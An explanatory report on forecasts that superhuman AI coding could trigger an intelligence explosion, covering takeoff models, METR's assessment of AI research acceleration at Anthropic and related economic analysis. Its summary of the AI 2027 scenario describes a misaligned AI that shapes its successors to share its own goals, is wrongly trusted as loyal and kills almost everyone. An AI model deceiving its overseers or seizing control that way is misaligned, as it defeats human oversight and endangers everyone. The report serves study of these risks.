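# Whether superhuman coding would lead quickly to a science-fiction-like world, and how to anticipate what follows

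## What does it mean to say that superhuman coding would lead to a science-fiction-like world?

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because better AI does better AI research. Writers have discussed the possibility since the 1960s, usually without saying much about how it would begin. In the 2020s, several forecasters proposed that it would begin when AI can do all the programming at a company that builds AI. They argue that AI research would then speed up enough to produce superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also argue that superintelligence would change the world as much as science fiction imagines.

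Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 that they all now expect AI to take over all AI research sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

### The milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. Choosing experiments means having ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply, and forecasters call skill at this "research taste". Carrying out an experiment means writing the code, then running and monitoring it. The runs use experiment compute, which is the computing power a company devotes to testing ideas rather than to training or serving its finished models.

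Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to know whether changing the training method would make a model better at mathematics. Until now, the researcher has needed human engineers for the parts of the coding that AI gets wrong. An *automated coder* would write, debug and launch the experiment from the researcher's description, without those engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the leading AI company as having an automated coder once it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact test, in which the AI alone, using at most 5% of the company's computing power, must keep the project moving as fast as human coders could without any AI.

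A *superhuman coder* does far more of the same work. The definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that a company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and that each agent finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. A job that takes the best engineer eight hours would then take 16 minutes, and a company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 agents. The researcher could have dozens of variants of the mathematics experiment coded in a morning. The company might not have enough chips to run them all, and people would still decide which ones are worth running.

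A *superhuman AI researcher* makes that decision. By the definition Lifland and colleagues use, a company at this stage would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI thinks of the mathematics experiment itself, weighs it against other uses of the same chips, reads the result and plans what to try next. The definition has loosened over time, which matters when comparing forecasts from different years. In April 2025 it required 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies, as the definition of the superhuman coder did. By December 2025 AI Futures Project had dropped both requirements and asked only for automated coding plus research taste equal to that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher.

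All of this could in principle happen with an AI that is mediocre outside its own field. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a more general system, a *top-expert-dominating AI*, as one that matches or surpasses the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The same system that runs experiments could also draft a merger contract or plan a clinical trial as well as the leading people in those professions. The test in the AI Futures Project's model covers only remote work, so it excludes jobs such as plumbing. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once.

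*Superintelligence* would produce work that no human expert could have produced. In the model, a superintelligent AI must exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project works through the calculation for an intermediate milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, by asking how rare a person of that ability would be. If the top researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median one, the AI must be six standard deviations above the top researcher, or nine above the median. If ability follows a bell curve, it is unlikely that anyone who has ever lived reached that level.

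### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate coding and superintelligence. A takeoff that lasts months, or a year or two, counts as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a median of about one year from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, with wide error margins, by simulating how much each milestone would speed up work on the next.

The length of takeoff is a separate matter from its date. Coding automation could arrive in 2040 and superintelligence six months later, or coding automation could arrive in 2027 and superintelligence decades after that. Readers also have to watch the word "fast", because older writers used it for something much more abrupt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the term, reserved it for a passage from human-level AI to superintelligence lasting minutes, hours or days. In popular writing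 the whole event also goes by "FOOM" or "the Singularity", names that appear in the introduction to a sceptical essay by Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

### Where the idea comes from

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

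Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, popularised the term "Singularity" in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also reported that novelists who tried to extrapolate technology honestly could not write believable stories past a certain point, because the characters driving events would be cleverer than the author.

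Bostrom's 2014 book described the intelligence explosion with a rough equation. An AI's rate of improvement equals the effort and skill going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve further ("recalcitrance"). Once the AI supplies most of the effort itself, each improvement increases optimization power, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Much of the later dispute is about which rises faster. In the same decade, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff and Paul Christiano for a slow one, in essays that the AI Futures Project counts among the qualitative forerunners of its own model.

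The current argument starts with a less capable machine than Good's did, so it needs more steps. Good began with a machine that was already better than people at everything, including designing machines. The forecasters of the 2020s begin with a machine that is better than people at programming, and have to show that it would lead to one that is better at everything else.

### The argument, step by step

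1. AI that can do all the coding at an AI company speeds up that company's AI research.
2. The faster research soon produces AI that can do the whole of AI research without people.
3. That AI builds successors that surpass people at all other kinds of thinking.
4. Those successors speed up science in general (a technology explosion) and then physical production, as AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots (an industrial explosion).
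5. Society changes beyond recognition.

Any of these steps can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. One such step is from faster coding to faster research. Forecasters use the word "uplift" for how many times faster AI makes work, and uplift in coding differs greatly from uplift in research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but progress in AI software only about 5 times faster, because the company must still wait for experiments to run and people must still interpret the results. Someone who thinks experiments are the main constraint will put the second number much lower.

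Full automation of research could also stall because getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher may be a scientific problem that requires new methods as well as more engineering. The same forecast gives this a 30% chance. It gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already have the research skills. These percentages are judgments based on little data, and nobody has a good record of guessing which abilities will be hard for machines.

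Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step that the newest forecasts take from AI research to all other fields. Those forecasts rest on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that AI is speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but has grown less comfortable with them, and now names experiment compute as a likely driver of the acceleration. Even if METR is right, Tadepalli argues, the estimate has no bearing on whether the resulting AI would master other fields. People who expect a long wait usually think that AI faces separate obstacles in other fields, such as slow data collection. They could see AI research fully automated without changing their minds about superintelligence. The objection is logically sound, and it shows why a single piece of good or bad news should seldom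 change a person's opinion of the whole argument.

At later stages, a brilliant design for a drug or a reactor still has to go through trials or construction, and voters, managers and courts may reject or delay the use of what AI produces. A government or a company could also deliberately stop the process at almost any stage. The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 explicitly leave out this possibility and describe what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible.

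A person can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have held, should give the whole chain about 33%. At 90% per step, the whole chain gets 59%. But success at one step should often raise confidence in the next. Eli Lifland, a co-author of most of these forecasts, made this point about takeoff in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He argued that if full coding automation comes soon, it must have needed relatively little extra computing power and few new ideas, which suggests that going from there to superintelligence would also take little of either.

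The world could still change substantially if progress stopped somewhere between superhuman coding and a science-fiction-like world. For example, an AI that matched experts at most remote jobs but never got any better would still upend much of working life.

### AI 2027

The best-known worked-out version of the argument is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* notes that people had proposed such scenarios many times before, but that this one is unusually detailed. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By early 2026 its AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027 China steals the company's leading model, which tightens the race between the two countries. OpenBrain reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, the superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in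 December. Meanwhile its staff find signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Someone leaks the warnings to the New York Times, and a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

The scenario then splits in two. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the AI shapes its successors to share its own goals. Robots build more robots from 2028. The United States and China agree to put AI systems in charge, both wrongly believing that the systems are loyal, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company changes to a safer way of building AI, and this works, although the company has only a few months to check. People survive, but Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, expects in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that by default a small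 group of technology magnates and government officials would end up with the power, which he calls "technofeudalism".

Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending the scenario. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year when they published, though their median dates were somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Lifland told AXRP that with only one ending the team might have looked more confident than it was, which was part of the reason for including a second. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027, just after OpenBrain builds its superhuman coder, as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was running at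 about 65% of the scenario's speed, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

### Scale and plot

Calling a future "like science fiction" can mean that the change would be as large as anything in the genre, as a robot-run economy or rule by AI would be. It can also mean that events will follow a particular story, with a stolen model, a leaked memo and a bioweapon. The argument from superhuman coding is about the size of the change. It would be correct if the change were that large, even if China stole nothing and no company resembled OpenBrain.

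The two kinds of claim have very different odds, because each added detail makes a story less probable. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the big points, such as whether AI would become misaligned, and then had to fill in details it knew were individually unlikely. The team gave the story's version of the AI's exact goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

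An uneventful forecast is not necessarily the safest. Lifland gave the example of some extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A forecaster who always predicts the most likely outcome for the next month will never include it, yet the chance of it happening within five years is about 84%. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that something extraordinary will happen while having very little idea what it will be.

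Whether readers reject the plot of *AI 2027* or find it gripping therefore has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Kokotajlo and colleagues measured the size of the change against history, predicting that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

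## How quickly could AI go from superhuman coding to superintelligence?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes nine months to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For the forecast behind the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI or extra computing power. They then divided each estimate by how many times faster AI would make software progress. If a step would take people three years and AI makes progress five times as fast, the step takes about seven months.

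| Step | Time for people alone (median and 80% range) | Uplift in software progress at the start | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | about 2 months |

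Uplift reaches 2,000 at superintelligence. It rises during each step, so the forecasters ran a simulation that increased it gradually. At a constant fivefold uplift, the first step would take almost ten months. The simulated median is about four months, because uplift climbs towards 25 and there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already has the research skills. The median estimates for humans working without AI add up to 118 years of research, which AI would complete in roughly one year.

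The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that it takes about ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best, which is a 50% increase in accumulated research. The gap between the best researcher and the superintelligent AI researcher is by definition twice as large, so they required two further increases of 50%, which takes the total from 15 years to almost 34. If the gap between the median and best researchers had taken ten years instead of five, the same rule would have given 60 years.

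An 80% range from 2.4 years to a million years is close to no estimate, and the uplift figures are not much more reliable. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three ways of estimating the uplift from a superhuman AI researcher. Multiplying the gains from all the ways such an AI could help gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The other two methods relied on small surveys and gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25 and were surprised that the two agreed so well. But both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one, which came from asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

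### Why faster coding runs out

Suppose a team spends five days writing the code for an experiment, then five days running it and working out what the result means. If AI reduces the coding time to nothing, the cycle takes five days and the team works twice as fast. Adding more AI coders would not shorten the cycle further, because the remaining time depends on how fast the chips run the experiment and how fast the team interprets the result.

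Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to do better than that, because abundant coding labour lets a company get more out of the same chips. Companies normally split their chips among many teams, since any one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. With instant coding, a company could give them all to its most important project, which might yield a gain of 1.5 to 3 times. AI coders could also redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale (1.2 to 2), and catch bugs before launch and stop failing runs early (another 1.2 to 2). Testing more variables at once adds a little, and the blind spots that identical copies share subtract a little. The product is 5.8, which the forecasters rounded down to 5. All of these gains are limited, because extra coders can't save any more computing power once every experiment is free of bugs and as small as it can usefully be.

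How much a shortage of chips would limit progress depends on whether labour can substitute for experiment compute. If it can, a large enough AI workforce will eventually find ways around the shortage, but if each new idea needs its own test that uses a lot of compute, progress will approach a ceiling set by the number of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure this using companies' responses to changes in the relative price of staff and computing. Their findings were inconclusive, according to the review of the evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A company could find out by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra chips, though that would be expensive. One estimate in the same review is that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments,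 which suggests that experiments matter a lot.

Better research taste helps even when the number of experiments is fixed. A company might run 100 experiments a month, of which four lead to an improvement. If an AI with better judgment chose 100 experiments of which twelve worked, the company would progress three times as fast on the same chips. This is why forecasters who expect a fast takeoff put so much weight on taste. The eight people in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey thought a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by median researchers, with a factor of about three coming from the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments, but they had no data on abilities beyond the human range. The true figure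 could be far lower if many experiments have results that no researcher could predict, however clever.

### Research taste and the threshold for a runaway

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the human-only-years method with a model centred on research taste. The mathematics of the model's final stage, in which AI improves itself without people, depends on two numbers.

Call the total research done so far R. It determines software efficiency S, which is how much capability a company gets out of a given amount of computing:

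S ∝ R^(1/β)

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency requires doubling all the research ever done, and if β is 2, it requires quadrupling it. But better software also makes better AI researchers, so the research done each month grows as S^m, where m measures how much research improves when efficiency does. Putting the two together gives

dR/dt ∝ R^(m/β)

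Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^β times as much research as the last one, but the AI does that research 2^m times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(β−m) times as long. If m is larger than β, each doubling is quicker than the one before and progress keeps accelerating, while a smaller m makes each doubling slower.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If m exceeds β by 0.5, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is about 20 months, unless some limit intervenes. If m is 0.5 less than β, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so the next three take about 8.5, 12 and 17 months. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, take about 20 months in the first case and 37 years in the second.

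The AI Futures Project estimated m from how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median researcher does, and from how quickly AI gains research taste as models improve. They based the second estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range on a variety of other measures. They based β on how much research past gains in software efficiency had required. Their median settings make β about 0.315 and m about 0.248, just on the slow side of the threshold. If only taste were improving, each doubling of research uplift would take 20% longer than the last. At these settings one doubling of uplift takes about four doublings of efficiency, so the slowdown per doubling of efficiency is only about 5%. In 38% of their simulations the doublings speed up, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*.

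The median result means little on its own, because raising m by a little over a quarter would reverse it, and nobody can measure m that precisely. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, and that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the value of any parameter.

A company can also reach superintelligence fairly quickly without crossing the threshold, because it will keep buying chips. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and he thought three years was long enough for that to matter.

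### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, whose work is the main alternative to the AI Futures Model, models the loop using the number of AI researchers. In his 2023 model, he divided AI research into many tasks and considered how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. With his settings at the time, the model gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

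His later work covers what happens once AI can do research as well as people. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Two researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much as one because they duplicate some of each other's work, so research grows as S^λ, with λ no larger than 1. The condition for a runaway is the same as before, with λ in place of m. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use its researchers to make the AI smarter.

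Davidson's version is easier to check against history, because under steady growth the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) measured effort by the number of human researchers and found that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which puts the ratio above 1 and favours a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues used growth of about threefold a year for both, which puts the ratio at 1. But one of the estimates they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to about 2.

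More precise growth rates would not fully settle how quickly AI could reach superintelligence. Research staff and experiment compute have both grown roughly threefold a year, so it is hard to tell from past data what would happen if AI multiplied the staff while experiment compute stayed the same. Some of what looks like software progress may also depend on growth in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues consider research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues conclusive on this point. It found that new algorithms have mostly helped large training runs, improving efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If companies stopped building larger training runs, some of these efficiency gains might stop too.

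### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, tried to work out whether the loop could already sustain itself. They call progress a *self-sustaining acceleration* if it would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or chips. For this to happen, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1

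The first number is Davidson's ratio, which they set at 1. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and found that doubling software efficiency should add about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if an extra 4.5 points of capability doubles the company's research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the second number, so they made a rough estimate. Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model comparable to Opus 4.8 made them four times as productive. The researchers think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain works out to a productivity increase of only 9% per point, a little over half of what the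 loop would need.

Naam puts the shortfall much higher. In the September 2026 essay, he argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepts that AI will improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. Companies may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also thinks that large gains in AI coding lead to much smaller gains in research progress.

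Naam's essay draws on the same economic model, and most of the gap between 9% and his figure could come from different estimates of how much AI speeds up research. If the other two numbers are unchanged, a fivefold to tenfold shortfall corresponds to research uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 times since February 2025, instead of four times. That lower estimate is reasonable, given that technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

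There are two reasons not to read either figure as a forecast. First, both describe a period when people still did much of the research. Davidson's calculation concerns a later time, when AI does all of it and every gain in efficiency enlarges the whole research workforce. The loop could therefore become strong after full automation even if it is weak now. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each extra point to rise, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Experiment compute could still limit the loop after full automation, but a low figure from 2025 and 2026 is poor evidence on whether it will.

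The second is that a loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still speed things up considerably. At half the required strength, an improvement leads to another half its size, then one a quarter its size, and so on, for a total of twice the original improvement. Such a loop would not explode, but as long as companies keep adding chips and staff, it would in time roughly double the pace of software progress.

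Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a summary also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion. He wrote in his introduction to the essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without one, and in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) he doubts that AI safety debates should centre on it.

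### Chips, training time and ceilings

If AI research runs short of chips, AI could help to make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes two feedback loops besides the one in software, in which AI can design better chips and help to build and run the factories that produce them. These loops would start more slowly, since a new chip design takes far longer to put into use than a new algorithm. But they could drive very fast growth even if the software loop stalled, perhaps eventually raising effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude. Better AI also brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already, although they warn that power, capital or the size of the economy may eventually limit it. The compute objection is therefore a stronger argument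 against a takeoff of a few months than against one of ten years.

Ord raises a different limit, the time from one AI to its improved successor, which he calls the *generation time*. In the accelerating example above, the fifteenth doubling would take less than two days, and nobody can currently design, train and test a major new model that fast. Ord proves that capability cannot grow to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If a generation never takes less than a month, there are at most twelve in a year, and each can add only a finite amount of capability.

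Ord's result still allows progress to be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed, provided that the improvement factor grows with each generation. Superintelligence also needs only a finite amount of improvement. By the fifteenth doubling in the example, efficiency would already have risen 16,000-fold. The practical question is how much each generation can gain. If a generation takes three months, a one-year takeoff has room for only four, so each must bring a very large improvement. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or rewriting the software around it, do not need a full training run and could be repeated much faster.

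The gains might also run out. Andrej Karpathy, Terence Tao and others have observed that AI working on its own mostly picks the low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it will strip them quickly and then be of little use. In that case, a burst of early discoveries would be a poor guide to progress on harder problems. How much this matters depends on whether the next model can solve those harder problems, and whether the discoveries made so far are enough to build it.

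Some parts of AI development have hard limits. If a program already gets half of the theoretical maximum out of a chip, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of the work long before others, especially those where a computer can easily check the result. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing, and that AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the computing for that process to nothing, the total falls only by half. The result would be what they call a growth spurt, an acceleration that ends when the unimproved process accounts for most of the computing. An outside observer would struggle to distinguish the start of a growth spurt from the start of an intelligence explosion.

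### Takeoff without automated research

All of these models start with today's kind of AI and have it gradually take over the work of a large company. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that superintelligence will probably come from a yet-undiscovered kind of AI, which would work things out for itself with a learning algorithm more like the human brain's. Large language models become useful early, he says, because they learn by imitating what people have written, but the new kind would be of little use until its algorithm worked well. Byrnes thinks it would then need only a little more work to surpass people, so takeoff would be sharp even if AI had done none of the research.

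Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. People with much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors invented science and industry without examples to copy, so a learning algorithm with this power exists. That does not show that anybody is close to finding it, or that the first working version in a computer would be nearly as good as the brain. The human-only-years method cannot quantify either. Byrnes also doubts that language models can reach superintelligence, but he could be wrong about that and still be right about how quickly a new kind of AI would take off.

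The two routes could also combine. Kokotajlo thinks the most plausible limitations of current AI are in learning continually on the job and learning from little data. He suspects that AI can automate most AI research without overcoming either, and expects the automated researchers to solve them soon afterwards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also combines the two views in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He has argued for a year and a half that current models are less productive at real work because they lack certain learning abilities, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. If automated researchers discovered a much better way for AI to learn, the values of m and β that forecasters had estimated from years of steady improvement would no longer apply, and takeoff could be faster than any of the forecasting models predict.

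## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

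The main published evidence is a benchmark index called AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval does not cover decisions about how to analyse the data. When METR varied those, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

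METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

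All these figures concern tasks with clear answers, and METR was unsure how well they carry over to messier work. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

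The only compensation METR took from Anthropic was free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

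Anthropic had already published a more cautious account in its August risk report, which described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2x, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's indicators.

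The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI could plausibly be the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the condition.

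### From a doubling to a forecast of 2027

Lifland and colleagues named METR's assessment as the biggest reason for their new forecasts. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). In *AI 2027*, the fictional company reaches that level five months later. In August 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the forecasters, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. He also gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, and they gave chances of between 35% and 65% that a top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

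They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra benchmark point brings | July or December 2027 |
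| Assume that AI software can improve itself at an accelerating rate, and use Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date. The forecasters ran many simulated futures in the AI Futures Model and kept only those in which AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the runs that fit both figures have slower growth.

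Filtering a model this way is reasonable if the model is roughly right and the world is following one of its faster runs. But the model gave what happened less than a 4% chance, which suggests that it may be wrong. If it is, the remaining runs may bear little resemblance to reality. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from benchmark scores, staff reports or automation figures from Anthropic. A bias in Anthropic's data would therefore affect most of the dates together. The forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown, and the forecast for a top-expert-dominating AI assumes that skill at AI research soon carries over to other fields.

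Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 also dates from November, but his reason was different. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid advance in mathematics did much to change his mind. That evidence is public and easy to check, unlike most of METR's, but progress in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, where testing an idea can require an expensive training run.

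### Why a large labour uplift gives a small rise in progress

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI companies improve their models by training them with more computing power and by finding better methods. AI assistance helps researchers find better methods faster, but it doesn't change how fast training compute grows. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, researchers have to find them three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If better methods supplied two-thirds, researchers have to find them 2.5 times as fast.

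Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and experiments. Cotra used a simple model in which the two matter equally:

speed of research ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, tripling the speed of research takes nine times as much labour. The table applies the same two steps to other levels of labour uplift. The range in the last column covers cases where better methods supply between half and two-thirds of progress.

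| Labour uplift | Speed of research on methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 to 2.3 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

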